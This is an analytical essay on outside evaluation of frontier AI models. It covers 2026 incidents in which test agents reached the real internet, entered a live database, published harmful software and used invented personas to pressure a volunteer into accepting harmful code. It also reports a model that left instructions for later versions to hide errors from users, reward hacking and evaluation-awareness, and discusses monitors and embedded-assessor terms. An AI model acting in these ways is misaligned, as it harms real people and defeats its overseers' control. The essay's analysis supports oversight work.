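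The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. One model got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data, and another published harmful software that 15 real systems ran. The two organisations that Anthropic initially managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Irregular also told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had broken into a real website in the same kind of exercise. The site happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Irregular reported related incidents involving other developers' models in the same testing environment.

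Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. By the formula above, an evaluator would need about 70,000 runs for a good chance of seeing such a case. But the formula requires independent runs from a single kind of situation, and four of the six came from one exercise with one target. Anthropic later rebuilt the scenario in which Mythos 5 had published the software, and found the model willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. At that rate, an evaluator would have a 96% chance of seeing this behavior at least once in two runs.

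So the behaviour was rare in Anthropic's records but common in the right circumstances. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and couldn't be solved within its limits. That gap is easy to see in hindsight, but it suggests that an evaluator may learn more from knowing how a company uses and tests its models than from tens of thousands of extra runs. The rebuilt scenario was a simulation, so the 80% may not hold in the real world.

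Someone also has to notice the behaviour when it happens. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, which dated from January and brought the total to seven runs. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that an automated filter selected. If a search catches only half the cases, an evaluator needs twice as many runs to find the same number.

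UK AISI's case differed because it had deliberately allowed internet access, to find out what the models could do under a real attacker's conditions. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on simulated networks in late July. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

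In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept harmful code into a public software project. The volunteer refused. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped the evaluation within about an hour. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but it admits that in several cases only a person's alertness prevented harm.

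Sol misbehaved in 1 of its 35 runs. If that was its true rate, a second set of 35 runs would have about a 36% chance of showing no misbehavior. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages and accounts for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Sol reused access details that another developer's agent had left in public.

### What the developers changed

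Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day its review began. External cyber evaluations of unreleased models stayed on hold for "several weeks", according to Reuters. Axios reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), dated 31 August, announced that outside testing had resumed under new conditions. They apply to any organisation that tests an unreleased model with reduced cyber safeguards:

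- The test runs in a sealed environment with no internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this each time before starting.
- The evaluator first has the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision.
- Somebody checks that the exercise has a solution, because agents facing an impossible task tend to look for one elsewhere.
- The prompt states what is off limits as an instruction. "You should not access the internet" is safer than "you do not have internet access", which may be false.
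- A monitor follows the model's reasoning and actions as they happen, and ends the run if the model goes out of bounds.

OpenAI had not gone as far by that point. On 4 August it announced a review of its approach to outside testing, covering internet access, lowered safeguards, monitoring and incident reporting, but it published no finished rules. Later that month it described stricter security for all its own work involving hacking or its new Astra models. Many training and evaluation jobs remained on hold until they met the new standard.

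UK AISI promised live monitoring and tighter control of its networks, and will now require a reason for each grant of internet access. It had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough.

These changes are sensible, but a sealed network is less like the one a criminal would use, so a model tested in it may look less capable than it is. Anthropic allows exceptions if it can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the agreed limits.

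### Does security justify less access?

Developers have real reasons to limit evaluators' access. An outsider can work out some of a model's size and design from its log-probabilities. A team that spends weeks getting past a model's filters ends up with working attacks that would be a target for theft. Evaluators who test for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The developer's staff also have to set up the access and answer questions, usually during the busiest weeks before a launch.

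Evaluators can reply that each of these risks has a known remedy. Charnock and colleagues list temporary accounts, records of everything a visitor opens, confidentiality agreements, background checks and supervised reading rooms, all familiar from other industries.

Bringing evaluators on site protects secrets, but it doesn't guarantee useful access. When METR investigated the Hugging Face attack, three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues point out that the researchers could not query the main model involved.

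More technical remedies are less mature. An evaluator's test can run on a developer's model inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer that keeps the sensitive material hidden, but at present everyone involved has to be online at the same time. A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a statement about its data or model is true without revealing the data. Both methods still need to become more efficient on large computations. They may soon suit narrow questions, such as whether a training set contains certain material, but probably not hundreds of day-long agent runs.

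The summer's incidents strengthen the case for security, but not for denying evaluators access to a model's internals. In both Irregular's and UK AISI's tests, the incidents came from a capable agent with its filters off and a connection to the internet. An evaluator needs only black-box access to run such an agent, and reading a model's activations doesn't enable the model to attack anyone.

Anthropic's investigation is some of the best evidence that evaluators need deeper access. In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had mostly believed they were in a simulation, relying largely on what they had written in their chains of thought. It then re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with altered evidence, and examined its activations. Making it clearer that the systems were real barely changed what the model did, unless the evidence was unambiguous. The activations were weak evidence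 that some of its statements didn't match its internal state. Anthropic now thinks the model's reasoning was biased towards a convenient conclusion, and regrets making such strong claims about its beliefs. An outside evaluator who could see only the chain of thought could easily have made the same mistake.

METR has better terms for its independent review of the incidents than evaluators have had for most pre-launch tests. It gets eight weeks, which both sides can agree to extend, and access to a wide range of transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information.

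Anthropic's new conditions may be hardest on small evaluators, which must now build and monitor a sealed environment before running any tests. A developer could spare them the expense by hosting the tests itself, but the evaluator would then depend on the developer's engineers. A developer's own environment also isn't necessarily safer, since the models that reached Hugging Face had escaped from one of OpenAI's environments.

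## The access terms that developers and private evaluators agree

Private evaluators can't demand access to a model, so they see what the developer agrees to show them. A full agreement settles which question the evaluators will study, which models and documents they get, how long they have, and where they work. It also settles who may join the team, which of the developer's employees they may talk to, how they can request more access, and who decides when the two sides disagree.

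The usual arrangement in 2025 required few of these terms because evaluators mostly tested the model from outside the company. OpenAI calls this open-ended testing. For GPT-5, it covered long autonomous tasks, scheming, hacking and the planning of laboratory experiments.

Developers could also release models without any outside testing. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey of developers let a company answer that it had commissioned no outside tests before release and skip to the next section. OpenAI listed the American and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs (since renamed Irregular) as its outside testers. It said it reports their findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides which findings are relevant.

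Evaluators were still working under similar terms in June 2026. METR assessed GPT-5.6 Sol remotely under a standard non-disclosure agreement. It received the model, a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report. Only the questionnaire covered OpenAI's own practices, and it gave METR answers rather than access to records.

For the Frontier Risk Report itself, METR had received much more, but it still depended largely on what the companies sent.

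### The pledges of September 2026

Embedded assessors can in principle find things that nobody thought to send them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for them using the example of the attack on Hugging Face. The problem arose long before the final checkpoint, so tests of that checkpoint couldn't have caught it.

Apollo's more general reasons each support a different kind of access. Evaluators need to see models before release because harm can happen during internal use. To assess a company's procedures, they need documents and people to question. Records of ordinary use become more valuable because models recognise tests.

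Anthropic was the first to promise access of this kind. In September 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to pace the development of frontier models, with embedded evaluators as the first step. Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same level of access as employees. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September that his company would do the same. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman called this "employee-like access".

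Apollo Research welcomed the pledges, but its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

The pledge is also vague, because AI companies don't show everything to every employee. A payroll employee at OpenAI presumably can't query an unreleased model. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a more useful standard that METR offered in October. Under that standard, outside researchers would ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", including the company's training code and simulation tools.

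### Anthropic and Faculty

Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty leading the work. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic says its embedded evaluators will be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. As described, this access matches the pledge.

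Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no settled standards for evaluators' access, reporting or funding. It therefore remains unclear whether Faculty can choose which training runs to observe, or what happens if a manager turns down a request. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, but this doesn't determine how many people Faculty will send or what they may access. Anthropic pays for the work and already had other business with Accenture, which matters more for Faculty's independence than for its access.

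Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits. In October, it gave six METR employees access like that of its own risk staff, who study similar questions. That access therefore comes close to METR's standard, and it seems to be the nearest any developer has come to keeping the September pledges.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In a document of 22 September, OpenAI set out what it wanted from outside assessors, based on two definitions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A safety claim is a specific statement about a model's safety that evidence can test, and it should name the conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity.

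OpenAI wanted several assessors to review different parts of its safety cases, according to their expertise. They would check whether the evidence was sound, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewarded deception. OpenAI also wanted outsiders to test its safeguards against jailbreaks and under realistic operating conditions.

This partly meets Cotra's complaint that companies don't make standard claims about risk that somebody could prove false. It also gives OpenAI a reason to limit access, since an assessor checking one claim mainly needs the evidence for that claim.

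On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The announcement includes common protocols on scope, the on-site environment, disputes and discussions with employees, but the individual terms differ a good deal.

The table below draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI's descriptions, and press reports. "Unclear" marks a term that these accounts leave open.

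| Term | Apollo Research | Goodfire | METR | Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Do models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and would their reasoning give them away? | What is happening inside models during training, and how can OpenAI correct unwanted behaviour? | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? A second assessment would cover monitoring | How well do OpenAI's own alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? |
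| Length | Four months | Unclear | Unclear | Six weeks from early December |
| Team | Six people | Interpretability researchers; number unclear | Unclear | Embedded staff; number unclear |
| Models and data | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data and results, monitoring systems | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the one run | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected tests; past transcripts; safety case documents |
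| Approval of staff | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI reviews and approves them |
| Access to employees | People OpenAI selects; Apollo may suggest names | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; terms unclear | Unclear | Pre-approved researchers, according to Mother Jones |
| Escalation route | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board committee; Transluce can also go to the committee directly |

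In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the score each attempt receives. Reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task as intended.

### What each team may examine

Apollo has the most ambitious brief. Six of its researchers would work full time for four months, a total of two person-years. OpenAI had reported a real case of the behaviour they would study, in which Sol, during its training, began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes both this finding and Apollo's terms.

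Apollo had already worked out what it wanted to check. In Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), dated 1 October, it listed four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue safely. The pilot covers much the same four claims, but OpenAI's wording, which Mowshowitz quotes, differs in places:

| Subject | Apollo's version in October | OpenAI's version in November |
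|---|---|---|
| Training | It did not incentivise subversion | The same |
| Testing | Strong tests suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion | Strong tests do not elicit subversion |
| Internal use | Models never attempted subversion | The same |
| Reasoning | Subversive reasoning would be detected | Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable |

The new claim about testing is easier to check but weaker, since models may recognise the tests. The change from "detected" to "detectable" is less welcome, because a model's reasoning can be detectable in a log even if nobody reads it. However, OpenAI also says that Apollo will assess whether its safeguards would detect covert behaviour, so the difference may not matter much in practice.

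Apollo's access should be particularly useful for testing the claim about training. According to UA.News, it includes code, datasets and the results of reinforcement learning runs, with the model's reasoning and rewards where available. Unlike an evaluator who sees only the finished model, Apollo can therefore check whether attempts in which the model deceived somebody scored better than honest ones, and it can query intermediate checkpoints to see when the behaviour appeared.

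The claim about internal use will be much harder to confirm. A single clear case would refute it, but to prove it Apollo would have to check everything the models had done. Its access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods, so at best it can report that it found no attempts in the records it saw.

OpenAI may also withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but it agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. This rule is good but hard to enforce, because almost anything about how a company trains its models could count as intellectual property. Apollo can't inspect the withheld information to check whether OpenAI's reason is genuine, although Apollo may explain publicly how its access was limited.

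METR has more freedom within a narrower scope. OpenAI will let METR sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Within the agreed limits, METR will choose which searches and experiments to prioritize, so it can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed.

However, OpenAI limited this first phase to one run. If a model learned to deceive its users in a smaller run, METR could assess the largest run well and still miss it. AVERI warns of this kind of mistake, which it calls portfolio blindness. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the assessment is "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October. METR had wanted to work out the worst plausible outcomes from a developer's AI agents. There is only preliminary agreement on METR's second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring.

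Transluce is to assess OpenAI's tests. It can run some of its own tests and tools on the models it receives and read transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. If it finds a kind of deception that OpenAI's alignment tests missed, that would be direct evidence of a gap in those tests, which OpenAI could fix before testing its next model.

Goodfire doesn't fit easily with the other three. It will analyse the internals of models to help OpenAI monitor training runs, fix undesired behaviour and improve alignment, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, because an expert hired to debug a company's models can help the company without checking its claims.

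If Goodfire's "deep access" includes the activations of OpenAI's internal models, as the work seems to require, Goodfire will be among the first outside evaluators to use white-box methods on a closed model.

### Time, place and people

Transluce's six weeks include at most 30 working days, more than the 20 in the European code. But a pilot that starts in early December runs over Christmas and New Year, when many of the people Transluce might want to question will presumably be away.

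The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had too little time for the amount of material. OpenAI initially allowed them only two days, though they had six in the end. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. Apollo's pilot is a big improvement on the 18 person-days these researchers had in total.

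The embedded assessors work at the offices of OpenAI, the company they are assessing. For Transluce, OpenAI also supplies the devices and infrastructure and pays for the computing power.

OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it can screen them for security concerns, confidentiality concerns and conflicts of interest. Few companies would give outsiders access to unreleased models without such checks. But a company could also use the checks to exclude a critic it finds especially difficult, so the screening affects the team's independence.

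Apollo may speak with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and it can suggest others. If an employee who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to NPR. An engineer who is worried about a training run therefore can't discuss it with them in any depth without OpenAI learning that she wants to. Some engineers will accept this, but the risk may be greatest for those with the most serious complaints.

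OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to employees who aren't on the list, and that it has a process for formally confirming what they learn informally. The four teams seem to have different rights. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of them "seem to really be allowed to talk to employees". Mother Jones reports that OpenAI pre-approves the researchers Transluce can consult, while Transluce's summary of its terms mentions approval only of Transluce staff.

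### Asking for more

No agreement can list everything assessors will need, because they don't yet know what they will find. Transluce can ask for more access during its assessment, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to the company's executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take a concern directly to the committee.

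Suppose that in her second week, a Transluce researcher finds transcripts in which a model deceived its grader, though the model had passed OpenAI's tests. She wants to know whether training rewarded the deception, but her access doesn't cover the reward records. An OpenAI employee studying the same question could probably open them or ask a colleague who had worked on the training run, but she has to file a request. If her contact refuses and she wins an appeal three weeks later, she has one week left to use the records.

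The appeal also stays within OpenAI. Transluce describes the committee as independent, and its members don't answer to the executives who refused the request as an ordinary manager would. But they serve on the foundation's board, and under the terms Transluce describes, neither side can take the matter to an outside arbitrator.

Transluce's best protection is probably publicity. It will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI can still refuse a request, but it has to expect readers to learn of the refusal. Publicity works better for a few important requests than for dozens of small ones, since readers are unlikely to care about minor refusals.

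### Did OpenAI keep its pledge?

By METR's standard, OpenAI has not yet given Transluce employee-level access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI's announcement promises "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", chosen according to what each evaluation needs. An employee studying similar questions would have fewer restrictions on which colleagues she could talk to and which runs she could examine.

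Von Arx's strongest objection, which she made to NPR, is that none of the assessors can read Slack, the messaging service that OpenAI's staff use. People often mention a strange result or a broken monitor to colleagues long before anyone writes it up, if anyone does. An assessor who gets only the finished documents may never learn that there was a problem to ask about. Von Arx also argues for interviews, in which employees can point out what the assessors have missed.

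Mother Jones argues that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say over so much or dictate different terms to each assessor. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but its first criticism rests on terms that the evaluators themselves have published. The second is weaker, because Apollo and Transluce are studying different things and can reasonably be given different material. It would be more worrying if OpenAI gave one of them less because it expected harsher conclusions, but there is no sign of that so far.

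OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, said the company expects to deepen the relationships over time and share what it learns to help establish industry best practices. Anthropic has also acknowledged that standards are unsettled, which lends some support to OpenAI's explanation.

The lack of an agreed standard might explain why the terms vary, but not why assessors can't read internal messages or talk freely with an employee who approaches them. Altman made his promise without waiting for a standard. METR and Apollo had also both published detailed proposals by the time OpenAI announced the pilots, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it fell short of METR's.

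Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, offers a better defence of narrow access. She wrote that OpenAI is giving them deep access to the tools and models that matter most for assessing key safety claims. If Apollo wants to know whether training rewarded deception, it needs the rewards and the transcripts, but not unrelated Slack messages. Narrow access also limits what an outsider could leak, accidentally or deliberately. The simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues partly support this defence, because more access helped a lot with some questions and hardly at all with others.

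This defence works for questions that somebody has already thought to ask, but the main reason to embed people inside a company is that they might find problems nobody has listed. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, likewise says that the access will help assessors "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". That will be difficult if OpenAI has chosen the documents and contacts in advance. Of the provisions in the four pilots, METR's freedom to set its own priorities best supports this aim, but it applies to only one training run.

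Critics also disagree about how to judge a partial step. Mowshowitz is glad the pilots are happening, considers the partners credible and the questions valuable, and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. But he suspects the company is retreating from its promise, because it presented the agreements as a way to meet its White House Accord commitments and left out Altman's stronger pledge of 12 September.

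ITPro gives a less generous account of OpenAI's motives, saying that political pressure forced it to act. California sued the company in the same week, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Both accounts could be partly right, since a company with no legal duty to admit assessors can still have strong reasons to be seen admitting them. If the pressure mattered, OpenAI may become less willing to widen access once attention moves elsewhere.

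There is some evidence that access will grow. Apollo calls its pilot a first step towards broader rights of access and disclosure. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027, with "broader and deeper embedded access", but haven't finalised the details.

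## Independence of money, staff and selection

OpenAI pays Transluce nothing for its six weeks at the company, but OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends. Anthropic both chose Faculty and pays for its work. British taxpayers fund UK AISI, which still can't test an unreleased model if the developer won't hand it over. Calling an evaluator "independent" therefore tells a reader very little until she knows the answers to four questions:

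- Who pays it?
- Who chooses it?
- What do its staff and owners hold in the developers, or hope to get from them?
- Can it afford to lose the developer's cooperation?

GAO did well on all four when it covertly tested chatbots in spring 2026. Congress funds it, a senator had requested the work, and the companies couldn't block its access to products already on sale. No one testing unreleased models in Britain or the United States is in that position.

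### Donors, fees and free credits

METR takes no money from AI companies and is funded mostly by donations. It names Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and UK AISI among its supporters. It also earns a little from advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Its first large funding came through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) puts METR's share at about $17 million of the $38 million for a collaboration with the research organisation RAND.

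CNBC (2026) reports that in August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million, raised over six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Donors may pay commitments over several years, so the figures aren't quite comparable. But with that much money promised and fewer than 50 full-time staff, METR can do without a developer's fee.

METR receives free access and tokens from developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to its *Featured Research*. In *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, counted the free access among the organisation's conflicting incentives. Several developers provided this access for research even when METR wasn't evaluating anything for them.

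Barnes also disclosed that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided that they weren't senior decision-makers and that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation that employees of frontier companies make or direct. This rule is stricter, although METR's summary of it doesn't mention shareholders who don't work for those companies.

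An evaluator that refuses developers' money can still face pressure from its donors. Many donors to an organisation that studies loss of control presumably worry about that risk, and they might be less willing to keep giving after a string of reassuring reports. METR's record doesn't suggest that it caters to them, since it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low.

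Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluation should grow into an industry like older ones, in which evaluators are paid fairly. Apollo therefore generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. It refuses work where the pay depends on the result, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

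By that norm, Apollo would ask OpenAI to pay for the four-month pilot. Two person-years of specialist work would probably cost at least several hundred thousand dollars, judging by AVERI's rough audit prices. Apollo's ban on pay that depends on the result stops a developer from buying a particular conclusion, but the developer can still hire a different evaluator next time.

AVERI is closer to METR. By August 2026 it had moved from planning pilots to carrying out an audit with Google DeepMind. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Brundage, when asked about payment, wrote that AVERI "didn't take any compensation for this work." AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts credits for using AI models from six named companies.

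FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, does paid consulting for developers and relies on disclosure to address the conflict of interest. In *We are committed to transparency*, it promises to publish the share of its revenue that comes from this consulting and to label research that draws on paid work. More evaluators should publish this share, because it shows how much they depend on developers. An evaluator can easily absorb the loss of a $500,000 contract that makes up 5% of its income, but might have to lay off staff if the contract makes up 60%.

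The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning tests, takes donations from AI companies. *ARC Prize Verified* states that the foundation names all its donors and gives them no privileged access to its hidden questions and no influence over what it tests or when it publishes. The donations are less worrying than they would be for METR, because a funder has less room to influence a score on a fixed set of puzzles than a judgement about whether agents could start a rogue deployment.

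### Faculty, Goodfire and the embedded pilots

Faculty has the clearest financial tie. According to CNBC, Anthropic announced that it would fund Accenture's contribution directly, "given the importance and urgency of this work", but said it thought long-term funding "should come from pooled or government sources." Accenture is so large that losing this contract wouldn't threaten it, but it also had other business with Anthropic to protect.

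Anthropic was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits that planned to pay for their own pilots. Self-funding would keep Anthropic's money out of their assessments, but only well-funded nonprofits can afford it.

Goodfire is tied to Anthropic through its ownership. According to Menlo Ventures' *Leading Goodfire's $50M Series A to Interpret How AI Models Think*, Goodfire got some of its earliest money from a fund that Menlo runs with Anthropic. Anthropic then joined the $50 million round, its first direct investment in another company. In Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A*, Amodei explains the investment as a bet on understanding how AI models work internally.

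OpenAI has given "deep access" to its internal models to Goodfire, which is partly owned by OpenAI's main rival. Mowshowitz also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If the report is right, Goodfire's shareholders know that the company it is assessing might one day buy their shares for a large sum. A shareholder who wants to sell to OpenAI could bias the assessment in OpenAI's favor, and one who competes with it could bias the assessment the other way, but there is no reason to think the two biases cancel out.

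Goodfire's independence matters less because the company works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who have good reason to want accurate findings. It would matter a great deal if OpenAI later cited Goodfire's work as outside proof that a model was safe.

Neither Transluce nor its staff will accept payment for the pilot. OpenAI covers the running costs, but Transluce can't keep any of that money.

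The table compares the six bodies on recent work.

| Evaluator and developer | Who pays for the work | Who chose the evaluator | Ties of owners or staff | What it would lose if the developer ended the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | OpenAI | No donations from frontier-company employees | Access and free tokens |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Unclear; its norm is to ask for market pay | OpenAI | Earlier joint research with OpenAI | Access, probably fees, and a research partner |
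| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers running costs | OpenAI | OpenAI screens staff for conflicts | Access and the planned 2027 assessment |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | Anthropic owns shares; OpenAI reportedly considered buying it | Access, and possibly a buyer |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Accenture has other business with Anthropic | Fees, access, perhaps other contracts |
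| AVERI with Google DeepMind | AVERI | Google DeepMind had to agree | No cash from frontier companies or executives | Access |

No outside body assigned any of these evaluators. An evaluator can adopt a policy of refusing payment, but it can't stop the developer from choosing which evaluators get access.

### What staff own and hope for

An evaluator with no financial ties to an AI company may still have a researcher who owns shares in the company she is testing. Former employees of AI companies appeal to evaluators because they know how the companies work, and some may still hold shares. Apollo excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from that organisation's evaluation. A sensible version of the rule would also cover shares in competitors, because a bad report on OpenAI could benefit someone who owns part of Anthropic.

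METR promises to reduce conflicts where it can and to disclose the rest in each report. Disclosure helps, but a reader who learns that one of eight researchers owns some shares cannot tell how much less to trust the report. Recusal removes the problem, but the team loses an expert it may badly need.

Neither rule covers the hope of a future job at an AI company. Barnes wrote that fundraising partly constrained METR's recruiting, given how much AI companies were offering. A nonprofit researcher who spends four months in a company's office may reasonably expect that the company could later pay her several times her current salary. This can affect how she writes about the company even if she hasn't applied for a job there.

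A cooling-off period is the usual safeguard against conflicts of interest when staff move between evaluators and the companies they assess. It bars a person who has assessed a company from joining it for a fixed time, and it can also bar former employees from assessing their old employer. OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and cool-off periods among the common protocols for its four pilots. A long ban protects a report better, but a year-long ban would rule out a job at the company for a year after an assessment that, in Transluce's case, involved six weeks of access. Evaluators already struggle to compete for staff, and long bans would make recruitment harder.

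Past collaboration is harder to handle, because recusal can't separate an organisation from its own expertise. Apollo Research had already worked with OpenAI on stress-testing training meant to prevent scheming, and on how models react when they know they are being watched. It will now assess whether OpenAI's training encouraged subversion. If the training did, one explanation might be that methods Apollo had helped to examine didn't work. Accountants call this a self-review threat. Replacing Apollo with a team that had never worked with OpenAI would remove the threat, but the assessment would lose much of the knowledge that makes Apollo worth inviting.

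Investors in for-profit evaluators also have a financial interest in the evaluators' work. Apollo announced in January 2026 that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which can have shareholders but also has a stated public purpose. Vals AI, a startup that tests how well models do industry-specific work, announced a $40 million funding round in August. Investors usually expect growth, which requires an evaluator to keep its customers.

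### Why a paid examiner might lean

An old worry is that examiners will favour the party they examine if that party chooses and pays them. This argument depends on four premises.

The developer prefers a favourable report. It can tell from past reports or reputation which evaluators tend to write them, and it can choose those evaluators again. The evaluator wants to be chosen again, and the work leaves enough room for judgement that a somewhat more favourable report wouldn't look false.

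Suppose an evaluator has to choose between a harsh and a mild report. Let V be the value it places on future work with the developer, m its chance of being invited back after a mild report, and h its chance after a harsh one. The harsh report then costs it:

(m − h) × V

In a hypothetical example, if future work is worth $1 million to an evaluator and reporting honestly lowers its chance of being invited back from 90% to 50%, honesty costs it an expected $400,000. The cost is zero if the future work is worth nothing to the evaluator or if the developer's reaction doesn't affect the next invitation.

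An industry can end up with lenient reports even if money influences no evaluator. Ten honest evaluators may differ in how much evidence they need before they call a model dangerous. If the developer hires the three who need the most, the published reports will be reassuring even though no one has toned down their findings. Rules about payment can't prevent this, because the bias comes from the developer's choice of evaluators.

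Arthur Andersen is the standard cautionary tale in financial auditing. It earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. An experiment in India provides better evidence on how common the problem is and whether changing the rules would fix it, which a single case can't show.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

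The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their pollution and report the readings to the state regulator. Normally the plant chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor.

Working with the regulator, the four economists took 473 plants and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

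- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the ordinary rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

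The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to pass a reading that should have failed. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly at the dirtiest sites. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones. This result is the most informative for other industries because it suggests that the false reports came from the arrangement and not simply from dishonest auditors.

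The experiment supports all four premises, at least for pollution in Gujarat. It also shows that auditors' bias can be very large and that reducing it doesn't require finding better auditors.

It is less clear how much of this applies to AI. An engineer can check an auditor's smoke reading by measuring again the following week. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR scored cheating, and repeating the measurement could not have established a true figure. This makes the problem worse in AI in one way, because a lenient judgement is harder to expose. It also makes the Gujarat remedy harder to copy, because re-checks only work when there is a true figure to compare with.

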